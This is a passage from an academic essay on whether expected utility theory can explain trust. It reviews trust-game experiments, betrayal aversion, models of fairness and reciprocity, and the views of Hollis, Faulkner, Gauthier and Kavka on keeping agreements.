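p × u($10) + (1 − p) × u($0)

This is at least u($5) exactly when p is at least q. We don't need to know how cautious she is, because q already reflects her caution. The same comparison works for someone who follows Buchak's rule from the section on the axioms, since her risk function applies to both bets in the same way.

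Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, report the results:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average chance of repayment that participants expected** | 45% | 59% |
| **Average chance they demanded in the lottery** | 62% | 75% |
| **Should have trusted, by their own two figures** | 30% | 30% |
| **Did trust** | 64% | 56% |
| **Trustees who repaid** | 79% | 90% |

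About twice as many people trusted a stranger as should have according to expected utility theory. Even if everyone whose stated odds favoured trusting did so, at least 34% of the participants in the first study and 26% in the second trusted at odds they said they would refuse in a lottery.

As the last row shows, however, trustees repaid so often that handing over $5 in the first study brought back $7.90 on average. Participants therefore trusted less than the actual repayment rate warranted, even though they trusted more than their own beliefs warranted. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes one explanation for their pessimism, which is that people find out when they have trusted someone wrongly but seldom find out that a person they distrusted would have been honest.

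The gap between estimates and facts may also mean that participants knew most people repay and acted on that knowledge, but gave a more cynical answer when asked for a number. Their true p would then be higher than their stated p, and trusting might have been a good bet. Participants may also have overstated the lowest odds they would accept, as sellers do when asked for their lowest price. Either mistake would make trust look less rational than it was.

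Uncertainty about the trustee probably doesn't explain the result. A lottery has known odds, while the trustor has to guess what a stranger will do. But this difference should have made people who prefer known odds, as Ellsberg's subjects did, *less* willing to trust.

The stakes were also small. When Dunning and colleagues ask trustors why they handed over their money, the most common answer is "It's only $5". This can't be the whole explanation, because the same people turn down a lottery that costs only $5. But their other reasons for trusting would presumably count for less against a month's wages than against $5. Students may also trust one another more than they would trust a stranger outside the university.

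### Telling people the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, avoided relying on stated beliefs by telling trustors the true chance of repayment. They first had 77 Cornell students decide what they would do as trustees, and 62% chose to repay. They then divided almost all of these trustees into two groups, one in which 80% had chosen to repay and one in which 46% had. Each trustor learned the rate for her partner's group and decided whether to trust him. She also decided whether to bet $5 on drawing a white ball from an urn that offered the same chance of winning $10.

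| | Chance of 46% (35 people) | Chance of 80% (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on the urn** | 29% | 78% |
| **Trusted the trustee** | 54% | 70% |

At 46%, trusting the trustee and betting on the urn each turn $5 into an average of $4.60, so anyone who is cautious or neutral about risk should keep the money. Only 10 of the 35 people bet on the urn, but 19 trusted the trustee. At 80%, people were about equally willing to do either.

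This is better evidence than the 2009 comparison because everyone knew the odds and made an actual choice. It shows that the odds influenced trust less than they influenced betting, though they may still have had some effect on trust. The rise from 54% to 70% could be due to chance, but an experiment with 75 trustors could easily miss a moderate effect.

Handing over $5 in the trust game also creates $20 for someone, whereas nobody else gains from a bet on an urn. This difference doesn't seem to explain why people trust more often than they bet. In a further experiment that Fetchenhauer and Dunning describe, 57% of participants trusted a stranger with €5, while 25% bet €5 on a coin toss. Only 28% took the bet when the toss also gave another participant what a trustee would have received. Concern for appearances doesn't seem to explain the extra trust either, since Dunning and colleagues found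 that people trust just as often when their decision is completely private.

Dunning and colleagues also compared trust with a game they modelled on the prisoner's dilemma. In both games, a student could take a safe $5 or choose an option that paid $10 if her partner cooperated and nothing if he didn't. In the trust game he responded to her decision, and in the other game they chose at the same time. Across two studies with 121 and 97 students, 63% and 56% took the risk in the trust game, but only 31% and 36% took it in the other. They had expected somewhat more cooperation from their partners in the trust game, by 5 and 15 percentage points, but this accounted for only part of the difference. The second game differed from a true prisoner's dilemma in that the risky option paid more than the safe one if the partner cooperated, so a student confident of her partner had the same reason to take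 the risk in both games.

### People who demand better odds from a person

The economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found the opposite pattern in *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004). In their experiments, a trustor could take a certain $10, in which case the trustee also received $10. If she trusted him instead, he chose between giving them $15 each and giving her $8 and himself $22. She could therefore gain $5 or lose $2. By Coleman's condition, a risk-neutral trustor should trust if the chance of repayment is above 2/7, or about 29%.

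Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each trustor for the smallest share of trustworthy trustees at which she would be willing to trust, rather than for a yes or no. If the actual share was at least that high, her partner's decision determined the result. Otherwise, she received the certain $10. Her answer determined only whether she accepted the odds, not what they were, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

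Other participants answered the same question about a lottery. For some, the lottery paid only them. For others, it also paid a second person what a trustee would have received, but that person made no decision.

| | Average chance demanded | Median |
|---|---|---|
| **Lottery that pays only the chooser** | 37% | 30% |
| **Lottery that also pays a second person** | 32% | 29% |
| **Trust game** | 54% | 50% |

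The second and third rows have the same payoffs for both people, so the difference of 22 percentage points must come from a person making the decision. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this betrayal aversion. Losing $2 to a dishonest partner feels worse than losing it to bad luck, so people demand better odds.

We can estimate how much worse it feels. Set the utility of $15 at 1 and that of $8 from the lottery at 0. Someone who demands a 32% chance in the lottery must give the certain $10 a utility of 0.32. Let the utility of $8 after a betrayal be −b. If she demands a 54% chance before she will trust, then

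0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × (−b) = 0.32

so b is about 0.48. For this average person, being betrayed is as bad as losing nearly half the difference in utility between $15 and $8. The figure is rough, since different people played the two games and each game had only about 30 choosers.

Betrayal aversion contradicts the view that a trustor cares only about money, but it is compatible with expected utility. A theorist can count "$8 because he cheated me" and "$8 because I was unlucky" as different outcomes, just as defenders of the theory count regret as part of the outcome in the Allais choices. Coleman's condition then still holds, with a larger L. But the experiment can't establish that people dislike betrayal itself. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that trustors might instead dislike giving up control or having to judge a stranger's character. They favour the betrayal explanation partly because,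 in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who had abused their trust.

*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) extended the experiment to Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, bringing the total to 833 subjects, including the original Americans. On average, people demanded a chance of a good outcome 15 percentage points higher from a trustee than from the equivalent lottery. The difference ranged from 8 points in Brazil to 25 in Oman. It was positive in every country, but it was not statistically significant in Brazil or China, and the evidence from Switzerland was weak. All the subjects were students, so apart from nationality the sample was hardly more varied than in the earlier work.

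### Can both findings be right?

Fetchenhauer and Dunning found that people accept worse odds from a person than from a lottery, while Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that they demand better ones. Fetchenhauer and Dunning think the results differ because the experimenters asked different questions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustors stated the minimum odds at which they would trust someone from a group, so they could protect themselves from betrayal by setting those odds high. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's trustors had to say yes or no to a particular person. Refusing would signal distrust of that person, which people seem reluctant to do even anonymously.

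One experiment suggests that people may be glad to avoid a situation that requires trust, but will trust once they are in it. Researchers told some participants that they already had a partner, and over 60% of these participants trusted him. They told others that they would get a partner only if they handed over their money, and about 35% did so. The possible payments were the same in both cases.

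The games also differed in their payoffs. A trustee who wasn't trusted received $10 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game and nothing in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's, so keeping the money may have seemed more selfish in the second game. Fetchenhauer and Dunning respond with data from Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, who offered people gambles that also affected someone else. When playing safe left the other person with nothing, 46% gambled, compared with 48% when it left both people with the same amount. In the comparison with the simultaneous game, the trustee also received $5 if the trustor kept her money, and most people still trusted. Unequal payoffs therefore probably aren't the main explanation. But a betrayed trustor lost only a fifth of her money in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game and all of it in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's, and no experiment described here varies both the size of this loss and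 the form of the question.

Another possibility is that people pay less attention to odds when they deal with a person. They would then seem too trusting when the odds are poor and too distrustful when the odds are good. This fits the experiment with 46% and 80%, though the difference at 80% was too small to be strong evidence. But it doesn't fit Bohnet and Zeckhauser's results. The actual chance of repayment in their game was only 29%, yet trustors were less willing to accept such odds from a person than from a lottery.

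Later evidence on betrayal aversion is mixed. Fetchenhauer and Dunning report that an experiment by Kessely Hong and Bohnet only partly replicated the original result. In *The Relationship between Interpersonal Trust and Non-Social Risky Decisions* (2019), Fetchenhauer, Ehlebracht and colleagues varied the payoffs of trust games and lotteries in two laboratory studies with 839 participants. They did not find that betrayal aversion guided the participants' decisions. The distinction between setting terms and answering a direct request is the best available reconciliation, but much of its support comes from the researchers who proposed it. A stronger test would ask people both questions about the same game, with the same payoffs and known odds.

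### How much expectation explains

Expectations and possible payoffs do affect trust. Dunning and colleagues report that people who come to think better of others' honesty trust more and earn more as a result. Chris Snijders and Gideon Keren varied the payoffs in a trust game and found that trust depended strongly on L/(G + L), the ratio in Coleman's condition. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* found that trustors respond more to changes in what they could win or lose than to comparable changes in the chance of repayment. Many never looked up how much the trustee stood to gain by cheating, although this is one of the best clues to whether he will cheat.

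The response to risk also varies between countries. In *The Elasticity of Trust*, Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser found that reducing the likelihood or the cost of betrayal increased trust more in Switzerland and the United States than in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Coleman's condition is consistent with this finding if people in these countries differ in their attitudes to risk and betrayal, but we could not have used it to predict which countries would show the larger increase.

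In a set of experiments that Dunning and colleagues summarise, differences in expected repayment accounted for only 9% of the variation in who trusted. This is consistent with trust being a bet, because two people who maximise expected utility and expect the same chance of repayment may still demand different odds. But differences in people's willingness to take risks should then account for much of the remaining variation, and they accounted for only 0.3%. Other researchers have found either no connection between risk-taking and trust or a weak one, with a correlation of about 0.25. Daniel Houser and colleagues found that attitudes to risk predicted how much people invested when a computer decided the return, but not when a person did.

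The 2009 studies give a rough upper limit on how much trust the bet can explain. At most 30% of participants both trusted and gave figures that favoured trusting, about half of all those who trusted. The other half accepted odds from a stranger that they said they would refuse from a lottery. If many of them understated their confidence in other people, the true share who did so is smaller, but the experiment with known odds found a similar excess of trust at 46%. Expected repayment alone therefore leaves much of the trust in these experiments unexplained. It also doesn't explain why Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustors demanded better odds. To explain both results, a theory of maximising agents has to include something besides the money, such as the pain of being cheated or the discomfort of treating someone as a cheat.

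## Does putting fairness and norms into the utility function rescue the explanation?

Expected utility theory does not specify what people want, so a theorist can keep the assumption that people maximise utility and respond to the evidence on cooperation and trust by revising what that utility depends on. Economists call preferences social when they depend on what others receive or intend as well as on one's own payoff. A trustee with such preferences may return money he could safely keep.

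### Disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, kept the assumption that people are rational and added only that some of them dislike unequal outcomes. In a game between two people, someone who gets x while her partner gets y has the utility

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

α measures how much she minds each dollar she is behind, and β how much she minds each dollar she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead, so α is at least β. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, because someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce her lead. For a selfish person, α and β are both 0.

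Suppose a trustee can keep $20 or split it evenly. If she keeps it, she is $20 ahead and her utility is 20 − 20β. If she splits it, nobody is ahead and her utility is 10. She splits it when β is above one half, because 20 − 20β is then less than 10.

The other parameter, α, explains why people sometimes pay to hurt someone. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer. But in experiments, most proposers offer between 40% and 50%, almost nobody offers less than 20%, and responders often reject low offers. If a responder with an α of 1 accepted $3 out of $10, she would be $4 behind and her utility would be 3 − 4 = −1. She would reject the offer, because both getting nothing has a utility of 0. She would accept $4, because its utility is 4 − 2 = 2.

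These preferences also change the prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an α and β of one half, a player's utilities are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 3 | −2.5 |
| **She defects** | 2.5 | 1 |

She now wants to do whatever her partner does, so two such players can cooperate in equilibrium. But she will cooperate only if she is at least 87.5% sure that her partner will, because she so dislikes being the only cooperator. Fehr and Schmidt show that in larger groups a single selfish member can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a shared project, even if they care a lot about equality.

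The model does less well with the trustor. In the game that Fetchenhauer and Dunning used, she starts with $5 and her partner with nothing. A selfish trustor who is neutral about risk should hand over the money if she thinks the chance of repayment is above 50%. If her α and β are one half, keeping the money has a utility of 2.5, repayment has a utility of 10, and betrayal, which leaves her $20 behind, has a utility of −10. She should then hand over the money only if she thinks the chance is above 62.5%. Any positive α raises this threshold above 50%, as long as α is at least β. Disliking inequality therefore gives trustees a reason to repay but makes trustors more cautious. It can explain trust only by giving trustors a reason to expect repayment, but participants trusted more often than their own expectations justified.

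### Repaying kindness

Fehr and Schmidt's formula includes what people receive but not why others acted as they did. In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), Rabin assumed instead that people will give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, and that they do so less as it becomes more expensive. He expected most people to reject 10 cents out of $1 in an ultimatum game, but to accept $1 million out of $10 million.

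One of his examples is a couple choosing an evening out. She prefers the opera and he prefers boxing, but each would rather go to the other's choice than go alone. If she thinks he is going to the boxing because he expects to meet her there, she has no reason to resent it and joins him. But if she thinks he is going while expecting her to be at the opera, she will conclude that he is spoiling his own evening to spoil hers. If she resents this enough, she will go to the opera to spoil his. He may reason about her in the same way, so both going out alone can be an equilibrium.

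He goes to the boxing in both cases, yet she prefers to join him in one and to stay away in the other. No utilities for the four combinations of events can produce both preferences. Rabin therefore let utility depend directly on what each player believes about the other's beliefs. To fit this into expected utility theory, we have to include more in an outcome than who went where and who received what.

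In the prisoner's dilemma, Rabin's model makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium when the stakes are small, because each player is doing the other a favour. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large or small the stakes are. The model covers only two players. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their formula because including them makes larger games much harder to analyse.

This kind of reciprocity differs from tit-for-tat in a repeated game. *Why social preferences matter* emphasises that people who reciprocate respond to friendly or hostile acts even when they expect no later gain. That describes a trustee who repays a stranger, but a trustor moves first, so she has no kindness to repay.

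### Are generous people consistent?

A preference for other people's welfare belongs in a utility function only if it is consistent. In 2002 the economists James Andreoni and John Miller tested this by having subjects repeatedly divide money between themselves and someone who had no say. The amount to divide and how much each unit was worth to the other person varied from task to task.

Suppose a subject can give any part of $60 to another person, and she gives $40 and keeps $20. In a second task she has $40, the other person receives $3 for every dollar she gives, and she gives $4. She keeps $36 and the other person gets $12. In the first task she could have produced the second result with $12 left over, and in the second she could have produced the first result with money left over. Unless she would rather see money go to waste, her first choice implies that she prefers the first result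 to the second, and her second choice implies the opposite, so no utility function of the two payoffs can represent her choices.

About nine in ten of the 176 subjects made fully consistent choices, and most of the others came close. Some kept everything, some equalised the payoffs, and some gave only when this increased the total payoff. So preferences about giving can be as consistent as preferences about food or clothes, at least when the recipient has no choices to make.

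But generosity of this kind doesn't seem to explain why people trust. Dunning and colleagues cite studies in which the amount people gave away in such tasks did not predict how much they trusted. In an experiment with Austrian children, about 70% of ten-year-olds and 27% of kindergarten children gave a bag of toys to another child who might repay them. When the other child could not give anything back, only 27% of the ten-year-olds and 17% of the kindergarten children gave up a bag.

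### What moves people to trust

As the previous section described, people are hardly more willing to bet on a coin toss when a win also pays another participant, which is evidence against the idea that trustors hand over money because they care about their partner's payoff. In a closer comparison, Dunning and colleagues changed only how the partner decided whether to repay. In one version he chose, and in the other he had to toss a coin. The coin slightly improved the trustor's odds, but the share of people who handed over their money fell from 67% to 44%. A utility function that includes only the two payoffs can't explain this drop, because the possible payoffs were the same in both versions.

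The previous section's comparison between the trust game and a simultaneous game also counts against such formulas, although the studies are unpublished. The games had the same payoffs, but about 60% of participants took the risk in the trust game and only about a third did in the simultaneous one.

People seem to see the two games as different kinds of situation. Online respondents compared the simultaneous game to poker, chess and roulette, and the trust game to helping a colleague or doing someone a favour. When the experimenters told students afterwards that the games were largely equivalent, many looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires.

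Dunning and colleagues think that people trust because they feel they ought to. Keeping the $5 suggests that the partner is dishonest, and participants rated keeping it as ruder when the partner could choose than when he had to toss a coin. Those who expected to feel tense or guilty about keeping the money were more likely to hand it over. This difference in feeling accounted for 13% of the variation in who trusted, compared with 9% for expected repayment and 6% for the pleasure of giving. How betrayed people expected to feel if they lost the money did not predict their decision. Of those who trusted, 41% said they did not want to or had mixed feelings, but only 18% said they should not or had mixed feelings about whether they should.

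The questionnaires are weaker evidence than the coin result, because someone who has just handed over her money may look for a respectable reason for having done so. Even if the reports are accurate, the feelings they describe explain only a small part of the variation. The coin also removed any chance of being treated well by the partner, which some people may value. Still, trustors were less willing to take the risk when the coin decided, which shows that the partner's freedom to choose matters to them.

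### Sen on commitment

If people trust out of obligation, it isn't clear that they prefer to trust. In 1977 Amartya Sen distinguished two reasons for helping others. You act from sympathy if someone's suffering upsets you and you help partly to feel better. You act from commitment if the suffering doesn't affect your own welfare but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong. Economists can treat sympathy as one more source of satisfaction, but Sen argued that commitment separates what a person chooses from what is good for her.

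Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. "The small one," the first boy says, and the second replies that he can't complain, since that is the one he got. This reply would be right if the first boy simply preferred the small apple. But he would have taken it out of politeness, while still wanting the large one.

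Defenders of expected utility theory can answer that they never equated preference with welfare. The first boy ranks "taking the small apple politely" above "taking the large apple rudely", and a utility function can represent that ranking. This is correct, but defenders who give this answer can no longer infer what makes people better off from what they choose, as economists often do. Dunning and colleagues describe an experiment in which people dressed as Santa Claus asked a shop's customers for donations. Direct requests raised donations by 70%, but also increased the number of people leaving by a side door by 30%. A customer who gives when asked and uses the side door when she can may have perfectly consistent preferences, but her donation is poor evidence that she was glad of the chance to give.

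### Two walkers and six inns

Martin Hollis thought that the problem lay in the theory's idea of reason, so that richer preferences could not solve it. Hollis (1998) argued in *Trust within Reason* that if reason only finds the best means to each person's own ends, it is incompatible with trust. Pelligra, in *Trusting in reason. Martin Hollis and the roots of plural rationality*, retells his main example, in which Adam and Eve walk along the Enlightenment Trail and have to stop at one of its inns. Adam decides whether to stop at the first, third and fifth inns, and Eve decides at the second and fourth. The sixth, where the trail ends, is called The Triumph of Reason. Their utilities are:

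| | Inn 1 | Inn 2 | Inn 3 | Inn 4 | Inn 5 | Inn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Eve** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Adam would stop at the fifth inn, because he prefers it to the sixth. Eve can foresee this, so she would stop at the fourth. By the same reasoning, Adam would stop at the third, Eve at the second and Adam at the first, where they get 1 and 0 although they could have had 4 and 5.

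This is a Centipede game, but Hollis uses it to make a different point from Sugden's. Pelligra stresses in *When reason says ‘we’. Martin Hollis and the pitfalls of individualism* that the payoffs already include everything Adam and Eve care about, such as affection, guilt and the wish for approval, so adding altruism can't solve their problem.

A rational choice theorist can reply that people who keep their promises have different utilities. Suppose Adam has promised to walk to the end, and breaking his word would lower the value of the fifth inn to him from 5 to 3. He would then go on to the sixth inn, Eve would have no reason to stop him earlier, and they would reach the end. Hollis's argument applies only if Adam would still rather stop at the fifth inn after counting his promise and his concern for Eve, and it is not obvious that Eve ought to trust him in that case.

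Hollis replies that having promised is a reason in itself. In the standard theory, each inn is the start of a new decision, and what Adam said earlier matters only through what will happen next, such as guilt or a bad reputation. Hollis rejects the explanation from repeated games for a similar reason. If Adam keeps his word only because Eve would punish him tomorrow, this explains his discipline but not why she trusts him. Hollis is also dissatisfied with the model in which each player suspects that the other may not be a maximiser, because it doesn't show that two people who know each other to be rational can trust one another.

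Hollis proposed a wider idea of reason that includes reciprocity, and wanted the walkers to think as a team. The book's last chapter, *Trust in the light of reason* (1998), contrasts returning a favour to the person who did it with a general kind of reciprocity, in which C owes something to D because A has helped B. His example is blood donors, who may give because strangers have given blood to others, though they will never meet the patients who receive theirs. Many donors would recognise this reason. Hollis would need a further argument to show that someone who ignores it is irrational, and he describes the book's ending as speculative.

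### Acting out of trust

Even someone who accepts that people value trust may doubt that they trust in order to achieve something. Faulkner (2014), in *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, distinguishes predicting that a person will do something from expecting it of him. Suppose a friend agrees to meet you for a drink and turns up only because the place is on his way home. You correctly predicted that he would come, but you may still resent him because you expected him to come for your sake.

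Faulkner describes a man going through a messy divorce who waits for his wife at an agreed place. She has often let him down, so he has no confidence that she will come, though he doesn't believe that she won't. According to the usual explanation of action, he waits because he wants to see her and believes that waiting will achieve this. Faulkner points out that the man can decide to trust her even though he lacks this belief.

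Expected utility theory has an answer to this, since it requires only a probability. The man might give her a 30% chance of coming and think the meeting important enough to wait. But Faulkner adds that while the man trusts her, he sets his doubts aside and reasons as if she will come. He might book a table for two but refuse an even bet that she will arrive. If we infer his beliefs from his choices, as Savage did, the two decisions may imply different probabilities. Something similar might explain why participants in the trust game handed over their money despite giving low estimates of repayment.

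Another answer is that the man wants to follow a norm of trusting one's wife. Faulkner agrees that such norms exist, but he denies that people follow them by wanting to conform. Suppose a shopkeeper hires someone with a theft conviction and leaves him in charge of the till. If the employee takes nothing because he thinks there is a hidden camera, he acts as an honest person would but isn't trustworthy. Faulkner thinks the same is true if the employee is honest only because a rule requires it and he wants to obey the rule. A trustworthy employee sees the shopkeeper's dependence on him as a reason to be honest.

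This argument counts against the view that utilities measure the desires that produce a choice. It doesn't affect the view that utilities only summarise choices, since a summary of the employee's behaviour need not describe his thoughts. But such a summary doesn't explain why he left the money alone. Faulkner doesn't claim that rationality requires trust. He accepts that it would not be irrational for the shopkeeper to install a camera, and that playing tit-for-tat seems fully rational.

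*The Problem of Trust* (Faulkner, 2017) considers Philip Pettit's suggestion that trustees repay because they want others to think well of them. Dunning and colleagues have some evidence for this, since trustees repaid less often when the trustor's decision was private. Faulkner objects that a trustor who knows nothing about her partner can't assume he cares more about her opinion than about the money. He prefers Bernard Williams's view that a society needs people to value trustworthiness for its own sake. Williams imagines a hunter who has just made a kill and would do better to hide it from his group. Everyone gains if people are honest about such things, but the hunter gains more if only the others are. Someone who values honesty just for its benefits will therefore sometimes have reason to lie.

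Williams thought that no argument starting from individuals' interests could establish this further value. That is a serious objection to Coleman, who tried to build social theory on the assumption that people are self-interested. But expected utility theory doesn't try to derive people's ends, and someone who values honesty for its own sake can still satisfy every axiom.

### Can a theory that allows any motive explain anything?

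Critics worry that this reply is too easy. If a woman hands over her $5, we can say that she values trusting people, and if she keeps it, we can say that she values money. If we choose her utilities after seeing what she does, no single choice can count against the theory.

In *Rational choice and trust*, Dowding (2003) answers Hollis from within rational choice theory. He calls it trivial to put trust into the utility function as one of the things a person values. He then proposes to explain how it got there through evolution, with genes rather than people as the maximisers. This evolutionary account would limit which motives a theorist could add only if it had evidence of its own. It also answers a different question from Hollis's, because a benefit to Adam's genes may explain why he tends to keep his word without showing him that he has a reason to.

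The better reply to the charge of emptiness is to specify the motive before looking at the choice, so that experiments can contradict the theory. Fehr and Schmidt did this by applying one formula, with values of α and β they considered plausible, to bargaining, markets and cooperation, and found that most individual choices were consistent with it. The formula also connects one person's choices in different games. A trustee who splits the $20 must have a β of at least one half, so she should also cooperate in the earlier prisoner's dilemma if she is certain that her partner will. If she doesn't, the formula is wrong about her. It does seem to be wrong about trustors, who respond to whether the partner chooses or tosses a coin.

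We could try to repair the explanation by assigning a disutility to refusal. In the first of the 2009 studies, participants on average demanded a 62% chance of winning in a lottery and expected a 45% chance of repayment. If $10 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, someone with these figures assigns 0.62 to keeping her $5 and 0.45 to betting on her partner. She will trust him if she thinks the disutility of insulting him is more than 0.17, about a quarter of the utility of her $5. Someone who assigns the insult a disutility of 0.20 should trust at 45% but not at 40%, and should keep her money if the partner has to toss a coin. Experimenters could test these predictions and measure the insult separately by asking how rude a refusal would be.

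However, the formula can't specify when refusal counts as an insult. Some experimenters have found that people cooperate more in a game called the Community Game than in the same game called the Wall Street Game, though Dunning and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent. The name doesn't change anyone's payoffs, so we need a theory of norms to predict its effect. Expected utility theory adds the claim that people weigh the norm consistently against money and risk.

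That claim could be false. If an obligation is one more source of utility, a large enough gain should outweigh it, as Rabin assumed. If it instead rules some options out, people should keep to it even as the gain from breaking it grows. The existing evidence doesn't decide between these views. Fehr and Schmidt report that the usual pattern of offers and rejections in ultimatum games persists at fairly high stakes. Rabin's prediction about $10 million rests largely on intuition, since few researchers could afford the experiment. Even if everyone did weigh obligations against money, Hollis could still ask whether Adam has a reason to keep his word when, all things considered, he would rather break it.

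## Can it be rational to keep an agreement when breaking it would pay?

Hollis's walkers face up to five decisions, but the same problem can arise with only two. Suppose two farmers' crops ripen a day apart, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. Getting help raises a farmer's utility by 10 units and giving help lowers it by 4, so each gains 6 if both help. The farmer whose crop ripens first promises to help tomorrow if her neighbour helps today. But she is about to sell her land and move away, nobody else will hear what she did, and she cares only about her own harvest and effort. Once her crop is in, helping will lower her utility by 4 and bring her nothing. If she maximises expected utility, she won't help. Her neighbour can foresee this, so he doesn't help her today, and neither gains anything.

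As Sugden recounts, Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that in an exchange of this kind, without a power to enforce the bargain, the person who performs second cannot assure the other that she will do her part. The usual remedies, repeated play and reputation, are missing here. The farmer would gain 6 if she were someone who keeps her word and her neighbour knew it, but she has no reason to keep it when the time comes.

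### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements even when breaking them would pay. He contrasted a straightforward maximiser, who takes whatever is best for her at each choice, with a constrained maximiser, who does the same except that she keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who are disposed to keep theirs. A constrained maximiser still defects against anyone she expects to defect. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, both kinds of player might use tit-for-tat, but only the constrained maximiser would cooperate with one of her own kind in the last round.

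*Rational Agent, Rational Act* (Darwall, 1986) explains that the argument requires people to be fairly "translucent", meaning others can often tell how they are disposed to choose. Sugden thinks this is less fanciful than it sounds, citing the economist Robert Frank's point that we send many signals we have not consciously chosen, so our intentions are not entirely hidden.

Whether constraint pays depends on how well people read one another. Consider a single prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 1, a lone cooperator gets 0, mutual defection gives each player d, and mutual cooperation gives each player c. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let q be the chance that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a cooperator while he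 sees what she is, so that he exploits her. In all other meetings, both players defect. The expected utilities are

constrained: d + rp(c − d) − (1 − r)qd

straightforward: d + rq(1 − d)

Both start from d, which everyone gets when nobody cooperates. The constrained maximiser gains c − d whenever she and another of her kind recognise each other, and loses d whenever someone exploits her. The straightforward maximiser gains 1 − d whenever he exploits someone. Constraint is the better disposition when

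rp(c − d) > rq(1 − d) + (1 − r)qd

Dividing both sides by rq(c − d) gives

p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + (1 − r)d/[r(c − d)]

This condition is Gauthier's, and Esmaeili (2021) quotes and derives it in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained*. In Gauthier's example, d is 1/3 and c is 2/3, so the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, mutual recognition must therefore be more than three times as likely as exploitation.

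| Share of constrained maximisers | p must be more than |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 11 times q |
| **25%** | 5 times q |
| **50%** | 3 times q |
| **75%** | 2.3 times q |
| **100%** | 2 times q |

Suppose half of a population are constrained maximisers, they recognise each other 80% of the time, and straightforward maximisers exploit them 20% of the time. A constrained maximiser then has an expected utility of about 0.43, and a straightforward one about 0.40. If the chance of exploitation rises to 30%, the figures are about 0.42 and 0.43, so the straightforward maximiser does better.

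The calculation treats r as fixed, which makes sense for one newcomer to a settled population. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model to allow for constrained maximisers who accidentally exploit someone, but argues that it still works only for a single newcomer joining people who follow simple rules rather than choose rationally. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on their choices. With recognition at 80% and exploitation at 20%, constraint is the better choice only if more than a third of the population are already constrained. Below that share, each person does better as a straightforward maximiser, and a population of only straightforward maximisers will stay that way. Gauthier's argument therefore shows at most that constraint can be worthwhile when enough other people are constrained.

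Translucency can also support cooperation between players who still maximise expected utility. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) models someone who believes that if he switched from his intended strategy, the other player might detect the switch and change strategy too. Take the earlier dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that both players intend to cooperate. If one of them thinks there is a chance α that his partner would notice a switch and defect as well, he expects 5(1 − α) + α = 5 − 4α from defecting. Cooperating gives him 3, so it is at least as good when α is ½ or more. This is the same threshold as for the chance of another round in the repeated game, because being noticed reduces his payoff by as much as later retaliation would. But the model doesn't help the farmer, because her neighbour has already brought in her crop and can't take his work back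 if he sees her change her mind.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case that removes the other person and leaves only the question of whether a rational agent can commit herself. In Sugden's version, a billionaire makes rational Rachael an offer on Monday. He will pay her $1 million if, at midnight that night, she intends to drink a toxin on Tuesday afternoon. The toxin causes a day of severe nausea but no lasting harm, and she would happily put up with the nausea for $1 million. A panel of psychologists with extremely reliable lie-detection tests will judge whether she intends to drink it. If they think she does, she gets the money at once and keeps it even if she never drinks.

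Kavka concludes that she can't win the money. When Tuesday afternoon comes, she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her sick. Since she is rational, she won't drink. She knows this on Monday, so she can't sincerely intend to. The obstacle is her lack of a reason to drink, not weakness of will.

Irrational Irene gets the same offer. She believes that forming an intention gives her a sufficient reason to carry it out, so she forms the intention to drink, convinces the panel and collects the money. As Irene drinks on Tuesday, Rachael points out that she is choosing nausea over no nausea. Irene replies by asking why Rachael isn't rich if she is so smart.

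McClennen, who used resolute choice to defend the Allais preferences, takes Irene's side. He judges a way of choosing by how well it promotes the ends of the person who uses it, and by that test resolute choice does better than Rachael's method. A resolute agent makes her plan on the assumption that she will carry it through, and sticks to it unless something unforeseen happens. This applies Gauthier's idea to one person over time. On Monday, Irene depends on what she will do on Tuesday, much as the farmer's neighbour depends on what the farmer will do. McClennen suggests in *Rethinking rational cooperation* (1998) that if people can coordinate with their future selves by following plans they have adopted, they may be able to coordinate with one another in a similar way. The standard theory allows people to coordinate with one another only through enforcement, which uses scarce resources,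 so they end up with less than people who could rely on one another.

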